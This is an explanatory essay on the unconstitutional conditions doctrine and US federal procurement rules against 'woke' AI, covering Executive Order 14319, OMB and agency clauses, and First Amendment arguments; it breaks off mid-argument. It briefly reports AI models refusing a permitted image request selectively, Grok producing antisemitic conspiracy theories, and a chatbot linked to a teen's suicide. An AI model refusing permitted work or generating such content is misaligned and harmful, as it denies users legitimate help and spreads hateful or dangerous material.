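# The unconstitutional conditions doctrine and US federal procurement rules against "woke" AI

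## What is the unconstitutional conditions doctrine, and where does it draw the line?

In American constitutional law, the unconstitutional conditions doctrine bars government from making a benefit depend on giving up a constitutional right, even where it could refuse the benefit altogether. The benefit can be nearly anything government provides. *Federal Funding Restrictions, Academic Research, and the First Amendment* (Edwards, 2025) mentions bail, tax breaks and falconry licences, and gives Florida's welfare rules as an example. The state wanted poor applicants to agree to drug tests before they could receive cash assistance, but a federal appeals court ruled that it could not make them waive their Fourth Amendment rights to get the money.

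The cases that follow concern the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. They matter to the technology industry because of Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which President Trump signed on 23 July 2025. The order required federal agencies to buy only large language models (AI models that are trained on large amounts of text and answer prompts in ordinary language) that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. Critics said this violated the doctrine.

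It is not obvious why there should be such a doctrine. Nobody has a right to a government contract, and an agency can cancel a purchase or decide it doesn't need the product. If it may refuse outright, offering the contract on unwelcome terms looks like a milder use of the same power, because the company gains an option that it can decline. Meyler (2025), in *Leveraging Institutions*, calls the problem notoriously difficult and borrows the legal scholar Mitchell Berman's description of it as the question of how to analyse an offer of something government does not owe, "conditioned on the offeree's waiver or non-exercise of a constitutional right".

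The standard answer comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Perry v. Sindermann* (1972). Robert Sindermann had taught in the Texas state college system for ten years, the last four at Odessa Junior College on one-year contracts. In 1968–69 he became president of a teachers' association, left his classes several times to testify before state legislative committees, and backed a plan to turn Odessa into a four-year college, which its regents opposed. A newspaper advertisement attacking the regents also appeared under his name. In May 1969 the regents let his contract lapse and issued a press release accusing him of insubordination, but gave him no official reasons and no hearing. A trial court threw out his suit, reasoning that he had no tenure and his contract had ended.

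The justices replied that Sindermann's lack of a right to the job did not matter. Government can deny a person a benefit for many reasons, but a few are forbidden, including the person's protected speech. If officials could withhold a benefit because of what somebody said, they would in effect be penalizing the speech, and could "produce a result which [it] could not command directly". The argument from the power to refuse is therefore wrong, because the reason for a refusal matters. The regents could have dropped Sindermann because enrolment had fallen, but not because he had testified. The Supreme Court did not decide whether his testimony was the reason, and agreed only that he should get the chance to prove it.

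Sindermann complained of being punished after he spoke. A condition in a grant or contract works the same way, except that the speaker knows the penalty before speaking.

Courts are most suspicious of a condition on a government benefit when it depends on which side the speaker takes. Viewpoint discrimination means treating speech worse because of the opinion it expresses, whereas a subject-matter restriction applies to all opinions on the subject alike. Meyler describes a clear example, *ACLU v. Mineta* (2004). Congress had barred transit systems that took federal funding from displaying advertisements promoting the legalisation or medical use of certain illegal drugs, but allowed advertisements against legalisation. A federal district court in Washington, D.C. held the condition unconstitutional, noting that the grant paid for transit and, apart from the condition, had nothing to do with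 speech. The court distinguished an earlier case, in which the Supreme Court had let Congress require libraries to install filters against obscenity and child pornography in return for internet funding, because it saw the filter rule as a limit on content that favoured no opinion.

### Inside and outside the programme

The government still need not be neutral about everything it pays for. Sam Bagenstos, a law professor at the University of Michigan, gives an easy example in the Knight Institute's *Employing the Anti-Leveraging Test to Effectively Protect Grantee Speech*. If the government funds a campaign in favour of immunisation, it can surely stop grantees from spending the money on anti-vaccine conspiracy theories. The Supreme Court therefore had to distinguish conditions that define what the money is for from conditions that use the money to influence something else. It did so mainly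 in two cases, both decided by five votes to four.

The first was the U.S. Supreme Court's *FCC v. League of Women Voters of California* (1984). Congress had created the Corporation for Public Broadcasting in 1967 to pass federal money to noncommercial radio and television stations, and no station that took a grant was allowed to "engage in editorializing". The Pacifica Foundation, which owned several such stations, sued along with the League and a regular listener. The Justice Department at first declined to defend the ban, telling Congress it could find no reasonable arguments for it, but reversed its position under a new administration.

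Most of Justice William Brennan's majority opinion concerned whether the ban served its stated purposes, such as keeping stations from becoming government mouthpieces. He thought it served them badly, since a guest or commentator could still voice the opinions that management could not. The part that lasted was his reply to the government's late argument that Congress had merely decided not to subsidise editorials. A year earlier, in *Regan v. Taxation With Representation*, the Court had accepted a similar argument when Congress denied charities tax-deductible donations for their lobbying. But a charity could lobby through a sister organisation with other money, whereas a station that got one per cent of its income from the Corporation could not editorialise at all, even with the other ninety-nine. Brennan added that a revised law letting stations editorialise through affiliates, with nonfederal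 funds, would plainly be valid.

Justice William Rehnquist found this unpersuasive. He pointed out that the grants paid for salaries, training and equipment, which support everything a station broadcasts, so the government could not subsidise a station without also subsidising its editorials. He also complained that Brennan had taken the point about sister organisations from a concurring opinion in *Regan*, not from the majority's reasoning. Both objections were raised again thirty years later.

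*Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), in which Rehnquist wrote for the U.S. Supreme Court's majority, concerned rules for Title X, a 1970 federal law that pays for family-planning services. None of its money may go to programmes "where abortion is a method of family planning". In 1988 the health department issued detailed regulations to implement that restriction. Staff on a Title X project could not counsel patients about abortion or refer them for one, even if a patient asked. The project could not lobby for abortion, supply speakers to promote it or pay dues to groups that spent much of their effort advocating it. It also had to be physically and financially separate from any such activity. Officials would look at premises, staff and records, and separate bookkeeping alone was not enough.

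The Supreme Court held that these rules were not viewpoint discrimination as defined above, though they look much like it, since a project could send a pregnant patient to prenatal care but not to an abortion provider. In the Court's view, the government had made a permissible value judgement in favour of childbirth and had "merely chosen to fund one activity to the exclusion of another". The rules were not an unconstitutional condition because they restricted only the project and not the organisation running it. A clinic that took Title X money could still advocate abortion, provided it did so elsewhere and with other funds.

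The outcomes of the two cases depended on what each organisation could still do with its own money. The broadcaster could not editorialise at all, whereas the clinic could still speak freely if it used separate rooms and staff.

### The pledge against prostitution

The government wanted silence in both of those disputes, but in *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013) it wanted a statement of belief. Justice Stephen Breyer, who had been in the majority, recounted the case at length when it returned to the U.S. Supreme Court as *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International, Inc.* (2020).

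The Leadership Act of 2003 put billions of dollars into fighting HIV/AIDS abroad, much of it through private organisations. It carried two conditions. The first, which nobody challenged, barred using the Act's money to promote or advocate the legalisation or practice of prostitution or sex trafficking. The second, the Policy Requirement, limited funding to organisations with "a policy explicitly opposing prostitution and sex trafficking". The American groups that sued over the second condition did not promote prostitution. They ran programmes such as preventing mother-to-child transmission in Kenya and limiting injection drug use in Central Asia. They wanted to take no public position on prostitution, because an explicit policy might offend some host governments and would make it harder to work with prostitutes, whom they needed to reach.

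Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for the Court, began by saying that a direct order to adopt such a policy would plainly violate the First Amendment. The question was whether the government could impose the same requirement through a funding condition. In a distinction lawyers still quote, he wrote that the government may generally set conditions that "define the limits of the government spending program," but not conditions that "leverage funding to regulate speech outside the contours of the program itself." "Leverage" here means using money for one thing to influence another, an idea from *Perry*.

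Roberts concluded that the Policy Requirement went beyond defining the programme and defined the recipient. The unchallenged condition already kept federal money from being used to advocate prostitution, so the pledge had to do something more. A group cannot profess a belief while spending federal money and then disown it, or claim to be neutral, on its "own time and dime", so the requirement also restricted what the group could say outside the programme.

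Relying on *Regan* and *Rust*, the government argued that affiliates solved the problem. Guidelines it had issued during the suit let an organisation take the money and make the pledge while a legally separate affiliate said what it liked, or the other way round. The Court rejected this argument. When a condition bans speech by the funded body, an affiliate can still provide an outlet for that speech. An affiliate does not solve the problem when the condition requires the recipient to hold a belief. If the affiliate is truly distinct, its speech does not express the recipient's own view. If the public sees the two as one, the recipient can speak its mind "only at the price of evident hypocrisy".

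Justice Antonin Scalia dissented, joined by Justice Clarence Thomas, who restated the core of the dissent in the 2020 case. In their view, the First Amendment protects people from being forced to speak but does not require the government to have no opinions. A government with a policy may ask those who carry it out to support it, much as the Constitution requires an oath of support from people who do the government's work. They saw no compulsion in the pledge because it was "the reasonable price of admission" to a limited programme that each group was free to decline. Bagenstos also quotes Scalia reviving Rehnquist's point that "Money is fungible", meaning that a charity that does its AIDS work at public expense has more of its own money left for causes that undercut the policy.

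That last point is true as economics, but the majority did not treat it as decisive. If the possibility that a grant frees up private money were enough to justify a condition, the government could attach conditions to everything a grantee says, and *League of Women Voters* would have to be decided the other way. The point about choice is harder to dismiss. Sindermann also had a choice, in a sense, since he could have kept quiet and perhaps kept his job. But his testimony had no connection with his teaching, whereas Congress had found that prostitution contributed to the spread of HIV.

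The 2013 victory protects American groups but not their foreign affiliates. The groups often worked through affiliates incorporated abroad, with the same name, logo and message, and the government kept demanding the pledge from those affiliates. In 2020 the Supreme Court upheld the demand by five votes to three. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that foreign citizens outside United States territory have no rights under the Constitution, and that a separately incorporated organisation is a separate legal person. He added that the American groups had chosen their affiliates and could disclaim the affiliates' statements. Breyer argued in dissent that this answered the wrong question, because the speech at stake was the Americans' own and audiences judge who is speaking based on what they see and hear, "not on corporate paperwork they will never see". His position is more consistent with the Court's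 2013 reasoning about hypocrisy than the majority's is.

### Government contractors

Unlike a grant, which is a form of support, a contract is a purchase. In June 1996, the Supreme Court held in two cases about local government that the government cannot be as choosy as it likes even when it is a buyer.

Keen Umbehr hauled trash for Wabaunsee County, Kansas, under an at-will contract, which the county could end without giving a cause. He persistently criticised the county commissioners, and they voted to end the contract or stop its automatic renewal because, he said, they resented the criticism. According to the official syllabus, which the University of Oregon reprints, the Court held that the First Amendment protects contractors from losing such contracts in retaliation for their speech, and sent the case back for the lower courts to determine whether this had happened. The First Amendment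 Encyclopedia's *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* overstates the outcome when it says the Court ruled that the county had violated his rights. Seven justices agreed with the holding. Scalia and Thomas dissented, warning of a flood of lawsuits and arguing that officials had long given contracts to their friends.

The protection is subject to a balancing test that the Court adapted from *Pickering v. Board of Education* (1968), a case about a teacher who criticised his superiors. The contractor must first prove that his speech was on a matter of public concern and that the county ended the contract because of it. Showing that he criticised the board and later lost the work is not enough. The county can then avoid liability by proving, on the balance of the evidence, that it would have ended the contract anyway, or by showing that its legitimate interests as a contractor outweigh the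 interest in free speech. Judges are supposed to view the county's interests deferentially when they weigh them. Even a contractor who wins may recover less if he found other customers, as Umbehr apparently had among cities in the county.

The US Justice Department sided with the contractor, arguing in its brief that the Constitution barred the county from ending the contract in retaliation for speech. It also argued that the courts did not need to balance competing interests on the facts of Umbehr's case.

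In the companion case, *O'Hare Truck Service v. Northlake*, a company alleged that the city had tried to coerce its political support. The U.S. Supreme Court held that government may not do this to a contractor without some justification beyond disliking the contractor's political associations. The justices refused to distinguish between employees and independent contractors, since officials could then avoid constitutional limits by relabelling jobs. They left the lower courts to decide whether to apply *Pickering* balancing or the stricter rule from the patronage cases *Elrod* and *Branti*, under which government may not dismiss employees for their party allegiance unless the job requires it.

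These rulings have two limits that matter for anyone selling to the government. First, they concerned punishment for things a contractor had said or declined to support on his own account, not a contract term describing the goods. Second, the Court noted that Umbehr's suit concerned an existing commercial relationship, and it expressly left aside bidders and applicants for new contracts who have no such relationship. The logic of *Perry* seems to cover them, because Sindermann had no right to his job, just as a first-time bidder has no right to a contract. But Sindermann was already employed, and the 1996 opinions do not settle whether first-time bidders are protected.

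### How firm is the line?

Roberts conceded in 2013 that the line between conditions that define a programme and conditions that reach beyond it "is hardly clear", because whoever defines the programme can always make the condition part of the definition. He relied on an earlier warning that Congress may not do this in every case, or the First Amendment would become "a simple semantic exercise". The Knight Institute's *Federal Funding and the First Amendment*, a research project on funding conditions, calls the current law "confusing and even incoherent".

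Bagenstos shows how serious the problem is with a hypothetical. Government could lawfully run one programme that pays for medical research and another that pays institutions to promote Israel's war in Gaza. Because spending laws often have several purposes, Congress might merge the two and fund medical research only at institutions that support the war. That support would then formally be part of what the programme pays for. Something has clearly gone wrong, but the distinction between conditions inside and outside a programme does not explain what, because applying it requires already knowing where the programme ends.

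One alternative is to ask how closely the condition relates to the benefit. Moreland (2023) groups several decades of cases under "germaneness" and admits that it is more a standard than a rule, though one with enough precedent to guide a court. This test easily resolves the Gaza example. It is much less helpful to the groups that won in 2013, because the pledge was arguably germane given what Congress had found about prostitution and HIV, as Scalia and Thomas more or less thought. A court that tested only for relevance might well have upheld the pledge.

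Bagenstos's own proposal stays closer to what the Court has done. He reads the cases as requiring government to arrange its grants so that recipients keep a meaningful and not unduly burdensome opportunity to speak for themselves on the relevant topics, even at some risk to the government's message. On this anti-leveraging reading, a judge checks whether recipients have such an outlet and does not need to find the true boundary of a programme. The charities in *Regan* and the clinics in *Rust* had an outlet, the broadcasters had none, and the AIDS groups were offered one that did not work. He applies the test to the Trump administration's demand that Harvard shut all its diversity, equity and inclusion programmes, and finds that the university had no way to continue any of them with private money.

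He raises an awkward counterexample himself. Under the Civil Rights Restoration Act of 1987, a university that takes federal money for any part of its work must avoid discrimination in all of it, and cannot exempt a privately funded department. He replies that those laws, properly read, govern discriminatory conduct, not speech, and that Congress could impose them on every university directly, without providing any funding. That seems right as long as courts keep the definition of harassment narrow.

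One drawback of this reading, which Bagenstos accepts, is that grantees will sometimes use the money the government saves them to contradict the government. The reading also depends on the point about affiliates that Rehnquist said the *Regan* majority had never relied on, and Bagenstos presents it as only one of the subrules that the cases might support. He also developed it for grants, where an organisation can keep two sets of accounts. A company that sells software to an agency has no grant money to keep separate, but it might be able to separate the version it sells to the government from the version it sells to everyone else.

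## What do the federal rules require of companies that sell AI to the government?

A developer can easily separate the government version of a model from the version it sells to others only if the rules concern the product an agency receives. It can easily give the government version different instructions, but both versions usually share the same training, so a rule about training would affect every other customer too. The federal rules include requirements of both kinds, and officials have rewritten them several times since July 2025.

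### The order

The White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), an order from President Trump, is addressed to agencies, not companies. It directs agency heads to buy only large language models (LLMs) "developed in accordance with" two requirements, the Unbiased AI Principles, and to write those requirements into contracts. It does not regulate private sales, on the ground that government should be slow to regulate how commercial models work. It also does not cover contractors' own diversity programmes, which a separate 2026 order addresses.

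The order's official rationale is that ideology built into a model makes its answers less accurate, and it singles out "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI) as one of the most destructive ideologies. It defines DEI broadly, covering both the suppression or distortion of facts about race or sex and the incorporation of concepts such as critical race theory, unconscious bias, systemic racism and "transgenderism". Distorting facts plainly makes a model less accurate. But scholars argue about systemic racism, and it is hard to tell whether a model that explains the idea well has "incorporated" it.

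The order gives three examples without naming any product. One model, when asked for pictures, changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings. Another refused to make images celebrating white people's achievements but made images celebrating the achievements of people of other races. A third told a user not to "misgender" anyone, even to stop a nuclear apocalypse. Two of these incidents involved pictures, although the order covers only LLMs, which it defines as models that respond in natural language.

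The two Unbiased AI Principles are truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Truth-seeking requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Ideological neutrality requires models to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that do not manipulate their responses "in favor of ideological dogmas such as DEI". Developers also must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for such a judgment or it is "readily accessible" to that user.

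Under that exception, an official who asks for the best case for affirmative action may get one. The order also told the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees agencies' spending and management for the president, to let vendors be transparent about ideological judgments by disclosing documents such as evaluations, specifications or the system prompt. A system prompt contains standing instructions that a model receives before the user's prompt, and it can differ between customers without retraining the model. Where practicable, OMB was to avoid demanding model weights, the numerical values a model learns in training.

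It is unclear how far disclosure protects a vendor. A vendor that discloses a judgment has not hidden it, but the ban on manipulating responses in favour of dogmas has no exception for disclosed judgments. An agency could accept that a developer had disclosed a slant and still refuse to buy the model because of it.

Agencies must put the principles into every LLM contract they make after OMB's guidance, and into existing contracts where practicable. A vendor that breaks these terms gets a reasonable period to fix the problem. If the agency ends the contract because the vendor did not fix it, the vendor must pay the decommissioning costs. The order does not define or cap these costs, which presumably include removing the model from the agency's systems. The order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government, so a vendor would need a term in its contract to insist on time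 to fix the problem.

### The OMB memo

OMB published Memorandum M-26-04 on 11 December 2025, three weeks after its 120-day deadline for issuing guidance. In the memorandum, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, OMB director Russell Vought (2025) restated both principles but omitted the order's words "such as DEI" after "ideological dogmas" in the neutrality sentence. Axios, in *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (2025), noted that "woke" appears only in the title of the order and that the guidance reads more like the government's approach to high-risk contracts. The omission changes the tone more than the law, because Vought could not amend a presidential order by memorandum.

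Most of the memo concerns documents. An agency seeking to buy an LLM must request at least four things from the vendor: the acceptable use policy, user guides, a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles (a general inbox is enough), and a model, system or data card. These cards typically summarise how the developer trained the model, what risks it found and how the model scored on tests. Large developers should be able to comply without much trouble, since they probably have most of these documents already.

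An agency may request more if its planned use calls for it, and Vought suggests that models the public will use may be one such case. It can ask for:

- system prompts, especially those on handling incomplete or contested information
- training steps that affect factual accuracy
- the types of output that safety filters block
- any training done abroad, and any changes made to satisfy a foreign government's regulations
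- the results and methods of bias tests

Vought mentions one kind of bias test that uses pairs of prompts on political topics. A tester might ask a model to criticise a Democratic policy and then a Republican one, and compare the answers. Agencies can also adjust their requests to suit the product. For a tool that summarises cybersecurity incidents, Vought expects truth-seeking to matter more than neutrality.

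Agencies often buy AI through resellers and software integrators that did not build the model. Vought acknowledges that these companies can supply information about the model only as far as its developer cooperates.

The memo is looser than the order in one respect. Trump required contract terms under which the model itself must comply with the principles, whereas Vought requires terms "addressing compliance" with them. A vendor could read that as little more than a duty to supply documents. But Vought tells agencies to identify the documentation requirements just described as material to eligibility and payment, meaning important enough that a breach can justify withholding money or ending the contract. A vendor that refused to supply a model card would therefore clearly risk those penalties. One slanted answer from its model might not put it at risk, provided it agreed to correct the problem.

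Vought exempted national security systems, a legal category that includes systems used for intelligence and military work, but encouraged agencies to apply the memo to them where practicable. He gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their procurement policies, including by adding a process for staff to report outputs that violate the principles. The memo expires on 11 December 2027, two years after it was issued, unless OMB's director decides otherwise.

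### The Energy Department's version

The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) is a letter to its contracting officers dated 8 May, about two months after OMB's deadline. It includes a ready-made contract clause that is considerably stricter than OMB's memo.

Under the clause, a contractor's AI system may not systematically favour or disfavour "any political party, ideology, or viewpoint" in its default behaviour. The order forbids developers to encode ideological judgments intentionally, but a model could breach the department's clause even if its slant is unintentional. Disclosing a slant also protects a contractor less under the clause than under the order. The letter repeats the order's exception for judgments that are readily accessible to the user, but only in its definitions. The clause itself excuses a slant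 only where the user explicitly asks for a particular perspective.

In another respect, the clause is easier to satisfy. It covers the systems a contractor provides under the contract and focuses on their default behavior, so a company could presumably comply by configuring a version for the government without changing its commercial model.

The contractor must test for bias, using prompt pairs where feasible, and recheck compliance every year. If the department finds systematic bias, the contractor must correct it at no extra charge. Compliance is a condition of payment. If the contractor still fails after a period to correct the problem, the department may withhold payments or end the contract, and it can record the failure in the performance evaluations that agencies consult for later awards. Contractors must also impose the same terms on their subcontractors, at every tier.

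For now, the department has left out its management and operating contracts, under which outside organisations run its laboratories and other sites. It says this is because the policy is difficult to apply to research.

### Three versions of the GSA clause

The General Services Administration (GSA) arranges contracts that other agencies can use, so its wording can affect far more vendors than the Energy Department's. GSA released a first draft of its AI clause on 6 March 2026. *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) required contractors to make "commercial efforts" to ensure that their systems followed the principles. It named "Diversity, Equity, Inclusion" as an example of a forbidden dogma, three months after OMB had left DEI out. GSA copied the order's ban on encoding ideological judgments but not its exception for judgments that users request or can readily see.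 Another provision barred systems from refusing government requests because of a company's discretionary policies, though GSA added that this did not require retraining.

After industry criticism, GSA published a revised draft on 17 June. It dropped the ban on refusals and narrowed the clause in several other ways. According to *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026), the new draft was stricter only on the principles. Contractors now had to "ensure" compliance, with no mention of commercial efforts. GSA removed the reference to DEI but added a list of ways in which contractors must not embed partisan or ideological judgments. The list, as quoted in Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026), includes the selection of training data, fine-tuning (further training on a narrower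 set of examples) and system prompts.

The June draft addressed training more explicitly than the other federal texts. If it had survived, a contractor that deliberately selected training data to embed a partisan judgment could not have complied just by giving government users a neutral system prompt.

After receiving more than 75 comments, several of which objected to the principles, GSA replaced its proposed text with a much milder one on 28 September. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reported that the phrase "unbiased AI principles" had mostly disappeared, along with the ban on embedding partisan or ideological judgments. Contractors must instead use "reasonable efforts" to design, train and configure their models to prioritize accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity when users want facts or analysis. In effect, GSA weakened the truth-seeking requirement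 and dropped the explicit duty of neutrality.

| | March 2026 draft | June 2026 draft | Autumn 2026 text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor's duty | "Commercial efforts" to ensure the system follows the principles | "Ensure" the model follows the principles | "Reasonable efforts" towards accurate, objective answers |
| Neutrality wording | No favouring of dogmas "such as Diversity, Equity, Inclusion" | DEI not named, but training data, fine-tuning and system prompts listed | Ban on embedding ideological judgments removed |
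| Government tests | Yes, including for "unsolicited ideological content" | Yes, at any time and with the government's own benchmarks | Yes, including for "unsolicited ideological content" |
| Suspension of the model | Until the problem is resolved | Until the problem is resolved | At any time |
| Decommissioning costs after termination for cause | Reasonable costs, no cap | Cap set by the contracting officer as a percentage of contract value | Capped at 25% of the affected order |

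The cap makes the financial risk predictable. A vendor that lost a $2 million order (an individual purchase under a larger contract) would owe at most $500,000 in decommissioning costs.

The government's tests are harder to predict. Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’*, reports that Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, is unsure what "unsolicited ideological content" means. Even if a contractor has made reasonable efforts, an agency might therefore suspend its model after a test whose standard the contractor could not have known. Contractors must also provide, on request, documents and testing methods tied to "unbiased AI principles", although GSA has deleted the list of those principles. They have seven days to report any material change that materially increases bias in a model's outputs.

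### What binds agencies now

GSA issued the autumn text as a class deviation, which lets an agency depart from its published procurement regulation for a whole category of contracts before completing formal rulemaking. The deviation operates as policy until GSA withdraws it or adds it to the regulation, and adding it would involve another round of public comment. Contracting officers could use the clause immediately and had to use it from 19 October. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026), a blog post of 27 November, describes the clause as in effect, with formal rulemaking still to follow.

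GSA also planned to add the clause to its Multiple Award Schedule, a set of standing contracts from which agencies can order, through an update called Refresh 34. The law firm Wiley Rein reported in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* that the update was scheduled for 6 November. The clause already applied to new contracts regardless of any delay to the update, and contracting officers could choose to add it to existing ones.

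The order and the OMB memo still bind agencies, including GSA. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, told Will that GSA's options were limited while the order stood, but that its changes reflected how "unworkable" the requirement was.

The order requires every LLM contract to include terms making the model comply with the principles, but GSA's clause now barely mentions them. GSA might argue that its right to demand documents satisfies OMB's looser phrase, "addressing compliance". An agency that doubted this could write its own neutrality term, as the Energy Department did. A company might then sell the same model under two federal contracts, one requiring only reasonable efforts towards accuracy and the other making payment depend on ideological neutrality.

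## Do the rules make AI companies give up speech rights to win a contract?

Soon after Trump signed the order, Senator Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, called it unconstitutional interference with private speech and urged AI companies to fight it, according to Ars Technica's *Trump’s order to make chatbots anti-woke is unconstitutional, senator says*. Brookings' *Trump’s executive orders politicize AI* also described the policy as a First Amendment violation. But Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, wrote that the order was "likely constitutional" in a Lawfare article excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Evaluating the 'Woke AI' Executive Order*.

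To rely on the unconstitutional conditions doctrine, a company would have to show that it stands to lose a speech right and that the contract terms affect more than the product an agency buys. It would also have to explain why the government may not prefer one tool to another. A separate complaint is that the terms are too vague to follow.

### Is there any protected speech?

Companies would probably first cite *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a Supreme Court case about Florida and Texas laws that limited large social media platforms' ability to remove or demote posts. The justices sent both cases back because the lower courts had not examined everything the laws covered. But Justice Elena Kagan also wrote for the majority that a platform engages in expression when it selects and arranges other people's posts under its own standards, and that a state could not override those choices merely to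 "un-bias" a feed.

AI developers make similar choices when they select training text, write guidelines for contested topics and pay people to rate answers. If Facebook expresses a view by hiding a post, a developer arguably expresses one by training a model to discuss systemic racism in a particular way.

The comparison has limits. Kagan did not address feeds that respond only to what users do online, and a chatbot's answer depends heavily on the user's prompt. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who joined the majority, wondered whether a company makes an expressive choice at all if it lets an AI tool decide which posts are hateful. Three other justices dismissed most of Kagan's discussion of expression as nonbinding.

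In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida took up Barrett's doubt. Megan Garcia had sued the company behind the Character.AI chatbots after her 14-year-old son, a heavy user, died by suicide. The company argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbots' words. Judge Anne Conway wrote that she was "not prepared to hold" at that early stage of the case that the output was speech, though she let the company invoke its users' right to receive speech. Her ruling bound no other court. It also concerned a chatbot's output, and developers have a better argument under *Moody* that the First Amendment protects the decisions they make in training.

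The government could reply that nobody at the company reads an answer before the user does, and that developers often disown bad answers. After Google's Gemini drew racially diverse Vikings, the company apologised and called the images an inadvertent by-product (Oremus, *Trump is targeting 'woke AI.' Here's what that means*, Washington Post, 2025). Google would find it hard to claim afterwards that those images were its message.

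The order's ban on encoding ideological judgments covers only what developers do intentionally, and intentional choices most resemble an editor's. Evidence that a company deliberately shaped its model's answers on race would therefore strengthen its First Amendment claim, but it would also help prove that the company had broken the contract. The Energy Department's clause also covers unintentional slant, for which a company would have a weaker speech claim.

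A developer could also invoke the rule against compelled speech. Özden (2026), in *The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn’t Make*, discusses *303 Creative*, in which the Supreme Court held that Colorado could not force a designer to create wedding websites with a message she rejected. The designer distinguished custom sites, which express values, from pre-packaged ones. A model that a developer customises for an agency looks more like a custom site than its standard product does. However, Colorado threatened the designer with a penalty under a law that applied to her whole business, whereas an AI company can decline a federal contract and keep selling to everyone else. *303 Creative* therefore helps to show that a developer has a speech right at stake, but it doesn't show that the government can't ask the developer to give up that right to win a contract.

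The rules also require companies to disclose information, which raises the same issue on a smaller scale. Rozenshtein defended this part of the order on a Lawfare podcast episode, *Renée DiResta and Alan Rozenshtein on the ‘Woke AI’ Executive Order* (Frazier, Rozenshtein and DiResta, 2025). Under the *Zauderer* case, government may require businesses to disclose factual and uncontroversial information, such as the ingredients in food. He thought a system prompt would qualify because it is just a string of text, and that a buyer could reasonably ask to see it anyway. He was less sure about laws requiring developers to disclose safety risks, which are more speculative. A vendor's own bias evaluation probably falls between the two, because someone has to decide what counts as bias.

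### Does the condition stay inside the programme?

If training or output is speech, the next issue is how much of it the government is trying to control. Rozenshtein argued on the podcast that the order concerns only what agencies buy, so a developer could sell a "WokeGPT" to the public and a different model to the government. He conceded that there would be a First Amendment argument if the order had large spillover effects on how models communicate with general users, but he did not expect any.

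The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, argued that changing a model for the government would also affect consumer applications built on it. For example, a student asking ChatGPT about climate change would probably get answers similar to those an Environmental Protection Agency employee gets. The center also thought companies might placate the administration by advertising their models as neutral, without changing much.

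Their disagreement is partly about engineering. Rozenshtein said that developers have limited control over a base model, which learns from an enormous amount of text, but can easily give each customer a different system prompt. Renée DiResta, a researcher at Georgetown University, replied that the First Amendment concerns she had seen were about fine-tuning and alignment, which shape a model's values.

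System prompts can change a model's behaviour a great deal. Oremus recounted that xAI's Grok began producing antisemitic conspiracy theories after the company instructed it to put "truth-seeking" before political correctness. That episode suggests that a separate government prompt, though easy to write, may not produce the neutral answers an agency wants.

The order's wording does not settle whether a separate prompt is enough to comply. Agencies may buy only models "developed in accordance with" the principles, and development normally includes training. But the order lets vendors comply by disclosing a system prompt, which would make little sense if only training counted. A court would probably accept a separate prompt, especially since judges prefer to read government rules to avoid constitutional problems.

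The autumn GSA clause expressly requires a contractor to use reasonable efforts to "design, train, and configure" its model. But that duty concerns accuracy and objectivity, and what is reasonable presumably depends on the contractor, since a reseller cannot train somebody else's model. The clause also excludes AI that a contractor uses only internally, as Will reported, so it does not generally regulate how a company uses AI in its own business.

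Three hypothetical vendors, Alder, Birch and Cedar, each offer an AI assistant to a federal housing agency. When an official asks why black applicants receive fewer mortgages, all three assistants give systemic racism as the main explanation, and the agency objects.

Alder writes a system prompt for its agency accounts that tells the model to set out competing explanations and the evidence for each, and leaves its public model unchanged. Its unconstitutional conditions claim is weak because it has changed only what it sells to one customer, and complying is easier for Alder than it was for the clinics in *Rust*, which needed separate premises and staff.

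Birch is a small company with one model. The prompt does not fix the problem, and Birch cannot afford to train and maintain a second version, so it retrains the model for everyone. Students and newspapers that use Birch's product now get the answer that satisfied the agency. This resembles the broadcasters' position in *League of Women Voters*, where a station that accepted even a small federal grant could not air editorials at all. Still, Birch would have to explain why its own decision to sell a single model should limit what the government can buy. In *Rust*, the Court let the government make grantees bear considerable costs to keep funded and unfunded activities separate. Birch's claim would be strongest if a second version were technically or financially unrealistic, or if the agency insisted on changes to the public model itself.

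Cedar has a suitable government model, but the agency will sign only if the company publicly renounces DEI. This demand closely resembles the pledge against prostitution that the Supreme Court struck down in 2013. Having a separate model for the government doesn't solve the problem, because Cedar itself would have to profess the belief. Cedar therefore has the strongest claim, but the order's text doesn't require such a statement. Its principles apply to models, so an agency that demanded a renunciation from a company would be going beyond them.

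Markey's description of the order fits Birch and Cedar better than it fits Alder. Rozenshtein's defence assumes that most companies can do what Alder did. That seems plausible for large developers that already offer different configurations to different customers, but it is less likely to hold for small companies that build on other people's models.

### Viewpoint discrimination, or choosing a tool?

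The government can answer even Birch by arguing that it is entitled to a point of view. Under the government speech doctrine, it may favour a viewpoint in expression that counts as its own. An anti-smoking campaign, for example, need not include the case for cigarettes. Rozenshtein reasons that if an agency may hold a view, it may also buy the product it finds most useful. He relies on *Rust* for the point that the government can fund some speech without funding the alternative.

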